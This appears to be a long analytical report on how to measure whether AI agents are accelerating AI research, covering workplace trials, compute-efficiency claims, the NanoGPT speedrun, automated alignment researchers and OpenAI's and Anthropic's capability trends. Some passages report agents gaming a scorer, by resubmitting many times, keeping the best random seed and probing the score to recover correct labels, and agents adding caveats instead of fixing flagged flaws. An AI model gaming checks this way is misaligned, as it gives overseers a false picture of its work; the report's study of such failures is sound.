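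More time might not have helped the agents. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also had an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft and raised many of the criticisms that the judges later made. The agents needed to redesign their experiments in response, but they added caveats instead.

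Kirgis and colleagues had asked 12 of their collaborators for predictions beforehand. The median predicted chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30 percent, so the rejections weren't a great surprise. The agents' engineering was more surprising, because nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about it had expected the agents to get stuck in an endless series of errors.

This comparison isn't matched either. The original authors worked for months and the agents for six days, and no human researcher attempted the questions under the agents' limits. Many good researchers might also fail to produce a top conference paper in six days. The judges knew that AI had written the papers, might have preferred their own approach, and are co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues chose them anyway because ordinary peer review is unreliable. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the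 same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

The study covered only two questions, too few to estimate a success rate. Repeating one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced similar failures, so a flaw in the first setup is a less likely explanation. Newer models have since come out, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them on more papers.

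Claude Opus 4.8 beat experienced researchers' ideas in one study and fell well short of a conference standard in the other. The teams, time limits and subjects all differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the most obvious difference is that the agents working on alignment failures received a reliable score after every attempt, while those working on open questions had to judge their own progress. Which result matters more for research acceleration depends on how much of a developer's research resembles each kind of problem, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know.

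### Short tasks, clean scores and lost practice

The evidence is strongest for work that is short and easy to score. The developers in METR's trial worked on tasks that took a couple of hours, and Chen and colleagues' training runs took 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues expect progress to be slower on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each test takes much longer. The same applies to large training runs, which an AI developer may be able to attempt only a few times a year.

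Automatic scoring can also exaggerate success. METR's *Notes* reports that software project maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written code changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. Human judges are better, but they can miss errors too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks where people and agents may overlook the same systematic mistakes. If a trial ends when a reviewer approves the result, work containing such a mistake would count as finished.

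Learning can distort a trial's result. People new to agents may lose hours at first, so a brief trial would underestimate the eventual gain. In the 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but managing several agents at once may take longer to learn. Learning can also carry over between tasks. If an agent explains part of the code to a researcher on Monday, she will work faster on that part on Tuesday without the agent, and the trial will record a smaller difference.

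People lose practice at working without AI, which can raise the speed-up that a trial measures. Suppose a task took an engineer 10 hours in 2024. After a year of relying on agents, she would need 14 hours to do it alone and 5 hours with an agent. A new trial would report a speed-up of 2.8x, but she is only 2x faster than she was in 2024. The 2.8x figure measures what the company would lose if its agents disappeared tomorrow, while the 2x figure is closer to what it has gained since 2024.

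Old measurements only partly solve this, because the codebase has changed since 2024, other tools have improved, and today's tasks may be harder. A human completion time from two years ago is useful only if someone can repeat the same task on the same version of the code.

### A trial inside a developer

A frontier developer could run a better trial than METR's because it assigns the work and already logs much of it. The following design is for tasks that take up to a few days.

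1. **Draw the tasks from the company's own list.** The assessor takes a random sample of planned work from every research team. Staff can exempt a task for urgent reasons, but only before they know its assignment, and the assessor reports how many they exempted. This replaces the voluntary submissions that spoiled METR's follow-up.

2. **Describe, forecast, then randomise.** The person writes down what counts as finished and estimates the hours with and without AI. A computer controlled by the assessor then makes the assignment, separately for each type of work and each range of expected hours, so that the two groups stay similar.

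3. **Keep every task in its assigned group.** If someone secretly uses an agent or gives up, the task still counts where chance put it. Removing abandoned tasks would remove the ones that are slowest by hand. For these, the assessor can record the hours spent so far and report a range for the rest.

4. **Register the analysis.** Before the first assignment, the assessor deposits the main outcome, the stopping date and the rules for exclusions with an outside body. The developer can't then choose the most flattering of several measures.

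Staff would accept the trial more readily if only one task in five had to go without AI. The cost in precision is modest. Researchers usually analyse the logarithm of completion times, for which the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of tasks with and without AI, and σ is the variation that the forecasts don't explain. METR's first trial had 136 and 110 tasks, and its published interval implies a σ of about 0.62. With that value and 400 tasks split evenly, a true speed-up of 2x would typically have a confidence interval of about 1.77x to 2.26x. With 320 tasks in the AI group and 80 in the other, it would widen only to about 1.72x to 2.33x. Research tasks may vary more than bug fixes, and one person's tasks resemble each other, so the real intervals would probably be wider.

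The main outcome should be the total human time needed for an accepted result, including instructions, checking, colleagues' reviews and repairs over the next 60 days. For example, a first draft might take two hours with an agent and six without. The agent's version might then need 1.5 hours of review and an hour of repairs, and the version made without the agent 30 minutes of review and 15 minutes of repairs. Counting only the first drafts, the speed-up is 3x, but the totals are 4.5 and 6.75 hours, a speed-up of 1.5x.

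Because several agents can run at once, the trial should record human attention and elapsed time separately. Screen activity can show which task a person is working on, and the logs show when each agent starts and stops. The assessor also needs to know how much compute each group used.

Independent reviewers should score the results without knowing which group produced them, as in the procedure for assigning credit. They should judge whether the work is correct, whether they would accept it and whether it answers the original question. Removing agent logs and running all code through the same formatter would hide some clues about which group did the work.

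Tasks that last a few days can't show whether AI helps people choose better projects. To test that, the assessor could pair projects with similar goals, staff and chips, and randomly choose which project in each pair may use AI. If AI made no difference, the AI team would reach an accepted result first in ten or more of 12 pairs only about 2 percent of the time. A developer might refuse to withhold AI from 12 real projects for months. It could instead withhold agents only from planning and analysis, but the trial would then measure a narrower effect.

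A trial can overstate the speed-up from AI if participants are out of practice at working without it. Participants could have two weeks of practice without AI before their first timed task. The assessor could also restore an old version of the codebase and ask them to repeat, without AI, tasks that other staff completed that way in 2024. If they take much longer than those colleagues did, the trial's speed-up partly reflects skills that the company has lost.

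## Research gains per dollar of compute

To learn whether AI makes research more productive, an assessor has to compare the gains from the research with its total cost. Compute savings are a convenient measure of those gains, because much AI research aims to train equally good models with less compute, and developers know what their compute costs.

### Compute efficiency and effective compute

The compute efficiency gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the computation needed to reach the same model performance. If the old method needs 100 million chip-hours to reach a certain score and the new one needs 25 million, the gain is 4. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain. A developer that uses the new method for 100 million chip-hours has 400 million chip-hours of effective compute, so its model should perform as well as one trained with the old method for 400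 million chip-hours.

The gain can depend on the size of the budget. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define it as a function f of the old method's compute, C:

new method's performance with C / f(C) = old method's performance with C

Researchers compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network. The gain was about eightfold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one, which takes more compute to reach. They estimated a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. A claimed gain means little unless the developer also states the compute budget at which it applies.

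The measure works poorly for new abilities. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found a 44-fold gain in image classification, but cautions that this figure may strongly underestimate progress. When a model does something for the first time, nobody can measure how much compute older methods would have needed to do it, and the amount might be astronomical.

### Checking a claimed gain

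A claimed gain can shrink when other researchers test it, as happened with optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal values during training. Inventors of new optimisers had claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW, the standard choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten optimisers and found speed-ups of at most 1.4 times, falling to about 1.1 times on their largest models.

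To check a gain, an assessor should have the developer rerun the old and new methods to completion with equal compute. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimisers can flip late in training, so an assessor who stops the comparison early may pick the wrong one. The budget has to include all the computation, because some of the faster optimisers increase the work in each training step by up to 10 percent, which could cancel most of a 1.1-fold gain measured by the amount of training text.

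Both methods also need equal tuning. When a small model was trained with one widely copied recipe, changing only the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to its weights) made the AdamW optimiser up to twice as fast. Some claims of a twofold gain were based on comparisons with a badly tuned baseline. The assessor should allow each method the same number of tuning runs rather than give both the same settings, because even similar optimisers can need very different settings.

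Chance can produce a small gain too. Two runs of the same method differ slightly if they start from different random seeds, the numbers that set a model's starting values and the order of its data. Suppose the compute needed to reach the target varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percent. With one run of each method, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, too wide to confirm a saving of 10 percent. Eight runs of each method reduce it to about five points. The assessor should fix the number of runs in advance so that nobody can keep adding seeds until the result looks good. Repeating a very large run eight times would cost too much, so most repeats will have to use small models.

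But an assessor who tested only small models would overrate some methods and might reject the most valuable ones. The best new optimisers lost most of their advantage between 100 million and 1.2 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), while the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers from the University of Chicago report that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Testing at three or more sizes, each several times larger than the last, would show whether a method's gain grows or shrinks with scale, but only a frontier-sized run could confirm that the pattern continues.

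Finally, gains can overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements one at a time, and multiplying the results predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements combined gave a 7.9-fold gain. If ten teams at a developer each report a 5 percent saving in compute, multiplication gives a total saving of 40 percent, but the actual saving may be smaller because several teams may have fixed the same weakness. The assessor should ask for one model trained with all ten changes and one trained with none.

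### The full cost of a saving

A validated saving is only half of the calculation. The assessor also needs the cost of finding it:

- Experiment compute, including the runs that tuned and validated the method.
- Agent inference, at the developer's own cost instead of the list prices behind OpenAI's daily spending figures.
- Failed attempts, including whole projects that found nothing.
- Staff time, including the hours spent choosing the problem, building tests and instructing agents.
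- Review by colleagues and any repairs that follow.

Some methods also depend on compute used by an earlier project. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one. It kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute to train, but someone had to train the larger model first. When a developer trains a model this way, the assessor should count part of the larger model's training compute toward the project's total.

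In a hypothetical example, a developer plans a $100 million training run. An AI-assisted team and a matched human team each spend $4 million looking for ways to make it cheaper.

| | AI-assisted team | Human team |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute, including failures | $1.6m | $1.8m |
| Agent inference, including failures | $1.0m | $0 |
| Staff time | $0.9m | $2.0m |
| Review and repairs | $0.5m | $0.2m |
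| Total cost | $4.0m | $4.0m |
| Saving on the training run | $10m (10%) | $6m (6%) |
| Return per dollar | $2.50 | $1.50 |

Both teams spent the same amount, so the marginal gain from AI assistance is $4 million. The AI-assisted team found a compute efficiency gain of 1.11, and the human team found a gain of 1.06.

Now suppose that half of the AI-assisted team's saving disappears at full scale. Its saving falls to $5 million and its return to $1.25 per dollar, so the human team comes out $1 million ahead. If half of the human team's saving disappears too, the AI-assisted team is ahead again, by $2 million, and the human team has spent $4 million to save $3 million. The AI-assisted team has to keep at least 60 percent of its claimed saving to match a human team that keeps all of its own. A developer that publishes only small-scale results could therefore be wrong about whether AI assistance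 helped or hurt.

Leaving out the cost of failed ideas can distort the result just as badly. If the AI-assisted team tried many ideas and spent only $1 million on the one that worked, a developer that counted only that $1 million would report a return of $10 per dollar.

The return also rises with the size of the training run. The same 10 percent would save $50 million on a $500 million run, though the research would be no better. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a developer's return per dollar could improve every year without AI contributing anything. An assessor can remove this effect by valuing each year's savings on the same reference run.

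Assessors can check the project costs against company-wide totals. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that developers track how they divide compute among research activities and what share of research spending goes to compute. If the projects in the assessor's sample imply a total far below the developer's research budget, the difference may have been spent on failures that nobody recorded.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

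In April 2026, METR analysed the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Because every run uses the same hardware, a shorter run also costs less. Each record comes with its code and a description of what changed, so outsiders can check every gain.

From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. Some changes made the chips do more calculations per second without reducing the number of calculations, so this isn't strictly a compute efficiency gain.

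A METR researcher, with help from Claude Code, classified each idea by originality and source. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries produced a 6.7-fold speed-up, ideas they adapted from earlier work a 3.0-fold speed-up, and ideas they invented a 1.6-fold speed-up. Multiplied together, these factors give roughly the total speed-up. Only one of the first 20 records used an invented idea, but a third of the later ones did. The contest began with dated code, so early contestants could make rapid progress by catching up with published research.

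Relatively simple ideas also contributed most of the gain. Ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate made training about 21 times faster, and the deeper ones multiplied that by about 1.5, for a total speed-up of 31-fold. In one case, switching to a newly released software library made training 30 percent faster. This fits Anthropic's view that most AI progress is incremental, and it suggests that agents could contribute a lot without brilliant ideas. However, a deep idea can be worth more outside the contest than its share of the speed-up suggests. The Muon optimiser came from the third record, and the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. But it was also one of the optimisers whose advantage shrank to about 1.1-fold in tests by Wen, Hall and colleagues.

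Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent found that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, an error that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, and all were imported or adapted. This is weak evidence that agents lack originality, because if a third of recent records used invented ideas, four records picked at random would include none about 20 percent of the time.

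The speedrun shows which gains are real, but not how much compute and human effort went into finding them. Its results leave out failed attempts by both people and agents, and none of the four agent teams disclosed how much compute its agent used or how closely people directed it. Agents may also have seen later solutions in their training data. An assessor could use the speedrun for a better test by starting agents and people from the latest record and giving both the same budget.

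### Anthropic's 97 percent result

Anthropic has published a cost figure for one piece of research by agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, which are often wrong. As in Chen and colleagues' study, a method's score is the share of a performance gap that it closes, in this case the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels.

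In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, about 800 agent-hours in total, and recovered 97 percent. The agents' work cost roughly $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, which covers tokens and model training.

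The cost of the human researchers' work is missing. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues used in their later study, their time cost $16,800. On that assumption, the two sides spent similar amounts, and the agents got far more for the money. But this comparison leaves out the researchers' compute and the staff time behind the agents' result. Wen, Qiu and colleagues put "substantial effort" into making the tests hard to cheat, ran many earlier versions of the agents during development, and gave each agent a different research direction. A second team of nine agents without assigned directions made slower progress and finished with a lower score. A developer repeating this on a new problem would have to pay for much of that work again.

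The agents also started with working code for the researchers' methods, so they benefited from some of the seven days of human work. The researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones.

The 97 percent figure is uncertain because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. In the extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the best one and used it to train the next model. Agents also worked out some correct labels by changing one answer at a time and seeing how the score changed. As with Chen and colleagues' methods, a rerun on new data would be a fairer test.

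Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested two of the methods on other kinds of data. The best one worked on both mathematics and coding problems, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one method with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems, where it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. That method had recovered 78 percent of the gap in the original experiment; the 97 percent came from a different method. They suspect they applied it badly, and they didn't try some more promising ways of getting judgements from the model.

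The write-up gives no production-scale result for the 97 percent method and no results at sizes between the small test models and Claude Sonnet 4, so it doesn't show where the gains disappear. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a later study by Chen and colleagues, did better on this point. It reports that the agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they had trained on. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to perfect behaviour, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

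Even a perfect replication wouldn't give a return per dollar, because nobody has estimated what recovering this performance gap is worth in dollars. An assessor could ask how much extra compute or human labelling Anthropic would have needed to improve a production model by the same amount. Anthropic has tried one method at production scale, and so far, matching its improvement would have taken almost no extra compute or labelling.

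### Estimates of the yearly trend

If AI has sped up a developer's research, the developer's compute efficiency should improve faster each year than it used to. To detect this, an assessor needs to know the normal rate of improvement, but estimates of that rate vary widely.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which later work treats as the standard reference, found a gain of about threefold a year in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of capability and got about sixfold. They assume that:

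capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimates of k come from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The yearly gain is exp(Δb/k), where Δb is the rise in b among leading models over a year. The average values give exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But k differs considerably between the three families, and using each family's value separately gives yearly gains of 4, 5 and 20.

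*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each capability level, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. Across levels, the yearly gains range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, with a median of 16-fold and a weighted average close to 60-fold.

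In the comments on the full post, a critic argued that the results were too scattered for the method to be reliable, and that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, explained the high numbers. The author removed both models and still got a median of 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the second objection but not the first. Catching up to the frontier is also easier than advancing it, because a smaller model can be trained on a larger one's output. An audit of a frontier developer is mainly about progress at the frontier, so MIRI's figure is probably too high for that purpose.

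| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5–64x (95%, recalculated with newer data) |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability | 6x | 1–50x (across model families) |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Catching up with existing models | 20x (overall guess) | 2–200x (80%) |
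| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10x (one writer's guess) | 2–50x (80%) |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Cost of running open models at a fixed level | 3.2x | 1.5–6.8x (90%) |

The last estimate removes the effect of better hardware. Raw prices for a fixed capability fell much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, so a developer shouldn't present falling prices as research progress.

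Some of the measured gain may not come from new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues explain that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the growth in capability that compute can't account for. If a method works better at larger scale, its measured efficiency rises as the developer buys more chips, even if research has stopped. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes of this kind, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. This share is uncertain because they extrapolated from very small models. Epoch AI thinks better training data also explains much of the trend.

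An industry trend is a poor baseline for a single company. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that shared improvements raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it studied, while developers' own technologies made as much as a 61-fold difference in the compute needed to reach a given capability.

A modest acceleration would be too small to detect within this spread. If the normal gain is sixfold a year, research that moves 1.3 times as fast produces a gain of 6^1.3, or about 10-fold. Ho and colleagues' range of 1 to 50 includes both gains. Switching from an estimation method that gives 3x to one that gives 16x would look like a 2.5-fold acceleration (log 16 / log 3), even if research had not sped up.

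Ho and colleagues also used simulated data to test whether benchmark scores could reveal a sudden doubling in the pace of capability growth. Their method usually detected the doubling within two to three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration. If a real doubling had a one-in-five chance beforehand and the method never missed one, an alarm would be correct about 40 percent of the time.

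A developer could measure its own trend much more precisely, because it knows exactly how much compute it uses and can train models just for the comparison. Each year it could keep a complete copy of its training method and data, then train small and medium-sized models with the old and new versions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider such measurements fairly feasible, though a company may have to pay for models it will never use. They suggest that focusing on post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour, could reduce the cost.

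If the developer found a sixfold gain one year and a tenfold gain the next, each accurate to within 20 percent, the assessor could estimate the acceleration at roughly 1.1 to 1.5. The models would have to be the same sizes in both years, so that larger training runs couldn't account for the difference. The assessor would still have to find out how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from additional researchers and chips.

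## Progress measured across successive models

Few assessors will be able to retrain old and new models side by side, so most will start with the scores of models a developer has already built. Plotting those scores against time can show whether progress sped up and roughly when. It can't show on its own that AI was the cause, because the developer's chips, staff and training methods were changing over the same period.

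A common way to look for a change is to fit two straight lines that meet at a break:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is time, T is the date of the break, b is the yearly rate of progress before it and b + c is the rate after it. If a developer's models gained 10 points a year until January and have gained 18 a year since, progress is 1.8 times as fast as before. The lines would look the same whether agents had sped up the research, a new data centre had opened, or the developer had released a backlog of models from the year before.

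### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The paper gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models (models that have completed pre-training but not post-training) since GPT-3.5. Developers usually keep such measurements secret.

Log-perplexity, also called loss, is a model's average error in predicting the next token of held-out text:

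log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI's test is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, so it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 percent (a geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms). GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A recent model scored about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47 percent, and Pachocki says it began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) infers from the labels on OpenAI's chart that the recent model was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pre-training.

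Pachocki expects further new abilities to appear as loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better. For an audit of research acceleration, the level of loss matters less than how quickly it is falling.

### The bend in early 2026

METR fitted two lines to log-perplexity across OpenAI's series of 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. They plotted OpenAI's unreleased internal model but left it out of the fit. Log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older one.

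A sevenfold change in slope doesn't mean research became seven times faster. The ratio is high partly because the earlier slope was close to zero, which also makes the ratio sensitive to small errors in that slope. An earlier decline of 0.030 a year would give a ratio of 5.2, and a decline of 0.015 would give 10.4.

The earlier decline also wasn't steady. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, then by only about 0.008 over the next two years, to 0.902 for the reasoning model o3. A single trend line through the whole period averages the large early drop with two years of little change. thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4 almost three years later, and that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5 from February 2025. Part of the fall in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI's newer models back to a level the company had already reached.

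One plausible explanation for the stall has little to do with AI assistance. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an October 2025 article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it was short of chips and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve a model after pre-training. An Epoch AI analyst estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that continuing the old trend in model size would have taken at least 200,000 of them for a single run.

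gw argues that this delay should be the default explanation for the bend. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pre-training problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then scaled up on chips it had accumulated, loss would fall steeply without any help from agents. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but thinks METR should have included it.

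In a footnote, OpenAI similarly attributes the 2026 acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The company adds that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. OpenAI's usage figures fit this account. Before June 2026, its agents ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked, so heavy use of agents came after the acceleration began. Agents could have contributed more to the models that OpenAI trained later in the year.

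The footnote gives no breakdown, and Cotra and Denain discuss what additional data would help interpret the curve. One useful test would be to retrain small models with OpenAI's 2024 and 2026 methods. If the old methods did nearly as well at equal compute, most of the recent fall would be due to larger training runs. If the new methods did much better, the assessor would need to know when someone first proposed each one and whether an agent helped. An idea from 2024 that first reached a finished model in 2026 would improve the 2026 methods even if no agent had worked on it.

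### Problems with loss as a measure

thezvi also raises a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change of tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the new tokeniser splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens. The average error per token would rise by about 5 percent even if the model predicted the code equally well. GPT-4o's score of about 0.904 would then correspond to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and part of the stall would disappear. The change came in 2024, so it couldn't have caused a bend in 2026, but it could have made the earlier line too flat and the ratio of the two slopes too high.

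Measuring error per byte of text would avoid this problem, because a text's length in bytes doesn't depend on the tokeniser. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this measure when the company reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. That figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft used the same tokeniser and had access to the same test set.

The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it. Since every model takes the same test, an unlucky choice of files would raise or lower all the scores together. A test that happened to suit newer models would be a more serious problem. If agents wrote some of the code in the snapshot, models that had trained on similar agent-written code might predict it unusually well. An assessor could check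 for this by repeating the measurement on ordinary prose and on code that people wrote before agents were in use.

Even a perfect measure of loss would miss capability gains made after pre-training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* lists this among the weaknesses Pachocki admits, because step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

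IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports how Kaplan compared loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the AECI capability score rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 at nearly the same loss. An assessor who relied on loss alone would have recorded almost no progress at OpenAI during a year when reasoning models greatly changed its products.

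Loss is also hard to convert into a gain in research. Developers often model it as a power law that approaches a floor, E, as effective compute grows. Moving from loss L₁ to loss L₂ then requires effective compute to grow by this factor:

((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α)

The exponent α describes how quickly extra compute reduces loss. With an invented α of 0.1, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would mean that effective compute grew about sixfold if the floor, the lowest achievable loss, is zero, and about 95-fold if it is 0.5. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the floor. A developer can estimate the floor and the exponent from its own training runs, but outsiders can't do this from 13 points on a chart.

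### The steadier trend in benchmark scores

The ECI scores finished models, so it includes the effects of reasoning training. Its frontier, the best score to date, has no sharp bend in February 2026. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, describes its growth rate as roughly constant until it nearly doubled in 2024, and roughly constant again since then.

The ECI and OpenAI's loss figures can both be right. thezvi reads the loss chart as showing that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning. If those gains slowed as pre-training recovered, overall capability could have risen steadily while loss fell much faster. In that case, neither trend alone would show how fast OpenAI's research was moving.

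The 2024 acceleration didn't appear on every test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found none on one of its four measures, which is based on a set of unusual coding tasks called WeirdML V2. Models get only five attempts at those tasks and no external tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. A developer could therefore report faster or slower progress depending on which tests it chose.

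nostalgebraist also separated the index by developer. The industry's acceleration in 2024 turned out to be mainly OpenAI's, while Anthropic's models continued on their old trend. Anthropic's own slope roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible even in public scores. Each company sped up once, at different times, and each led the frontier after its own acceleration. So a steady industry frontier can hide a change inside one company, and an acceleration at one company may partly consist of catching up with another.

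### Anthropic's slope test

Anthropic judges whether AI has begun to transform its research by checking whether scores are rising faster from one model to the next. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which a model reaches when AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic tests for this by measuring how much faster scores are rising and working out how much of the change AI caused.

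Anthropic's AECI differs from Epoch's index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, guesses that the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's index depends more on mathematics at the high end. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely because he considers agentic coding more important for automated AI research. But a developer is likely to improve fastest on the skills it trains for most heavily.

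The choice of break date can greatly change the result. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, putting the break at Claude Opus 4.5 showed the rate of progress rising from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. Putting it one model later, at Opus 4.6, showed a rise from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the jump and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the older trend. Todd thought the most likely explanations for the jump were chance, catching up with rivals or an unusually large training run.

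Anthropic's later estimates moved closer to its threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version says AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but found it plausible that the figure had passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

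The company's system cards, which it publishes with each new model, show a similar rise. The September card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### METR's check of the slope

In the most thorough outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This was higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because METR added scores from newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of these as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between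 July and October.

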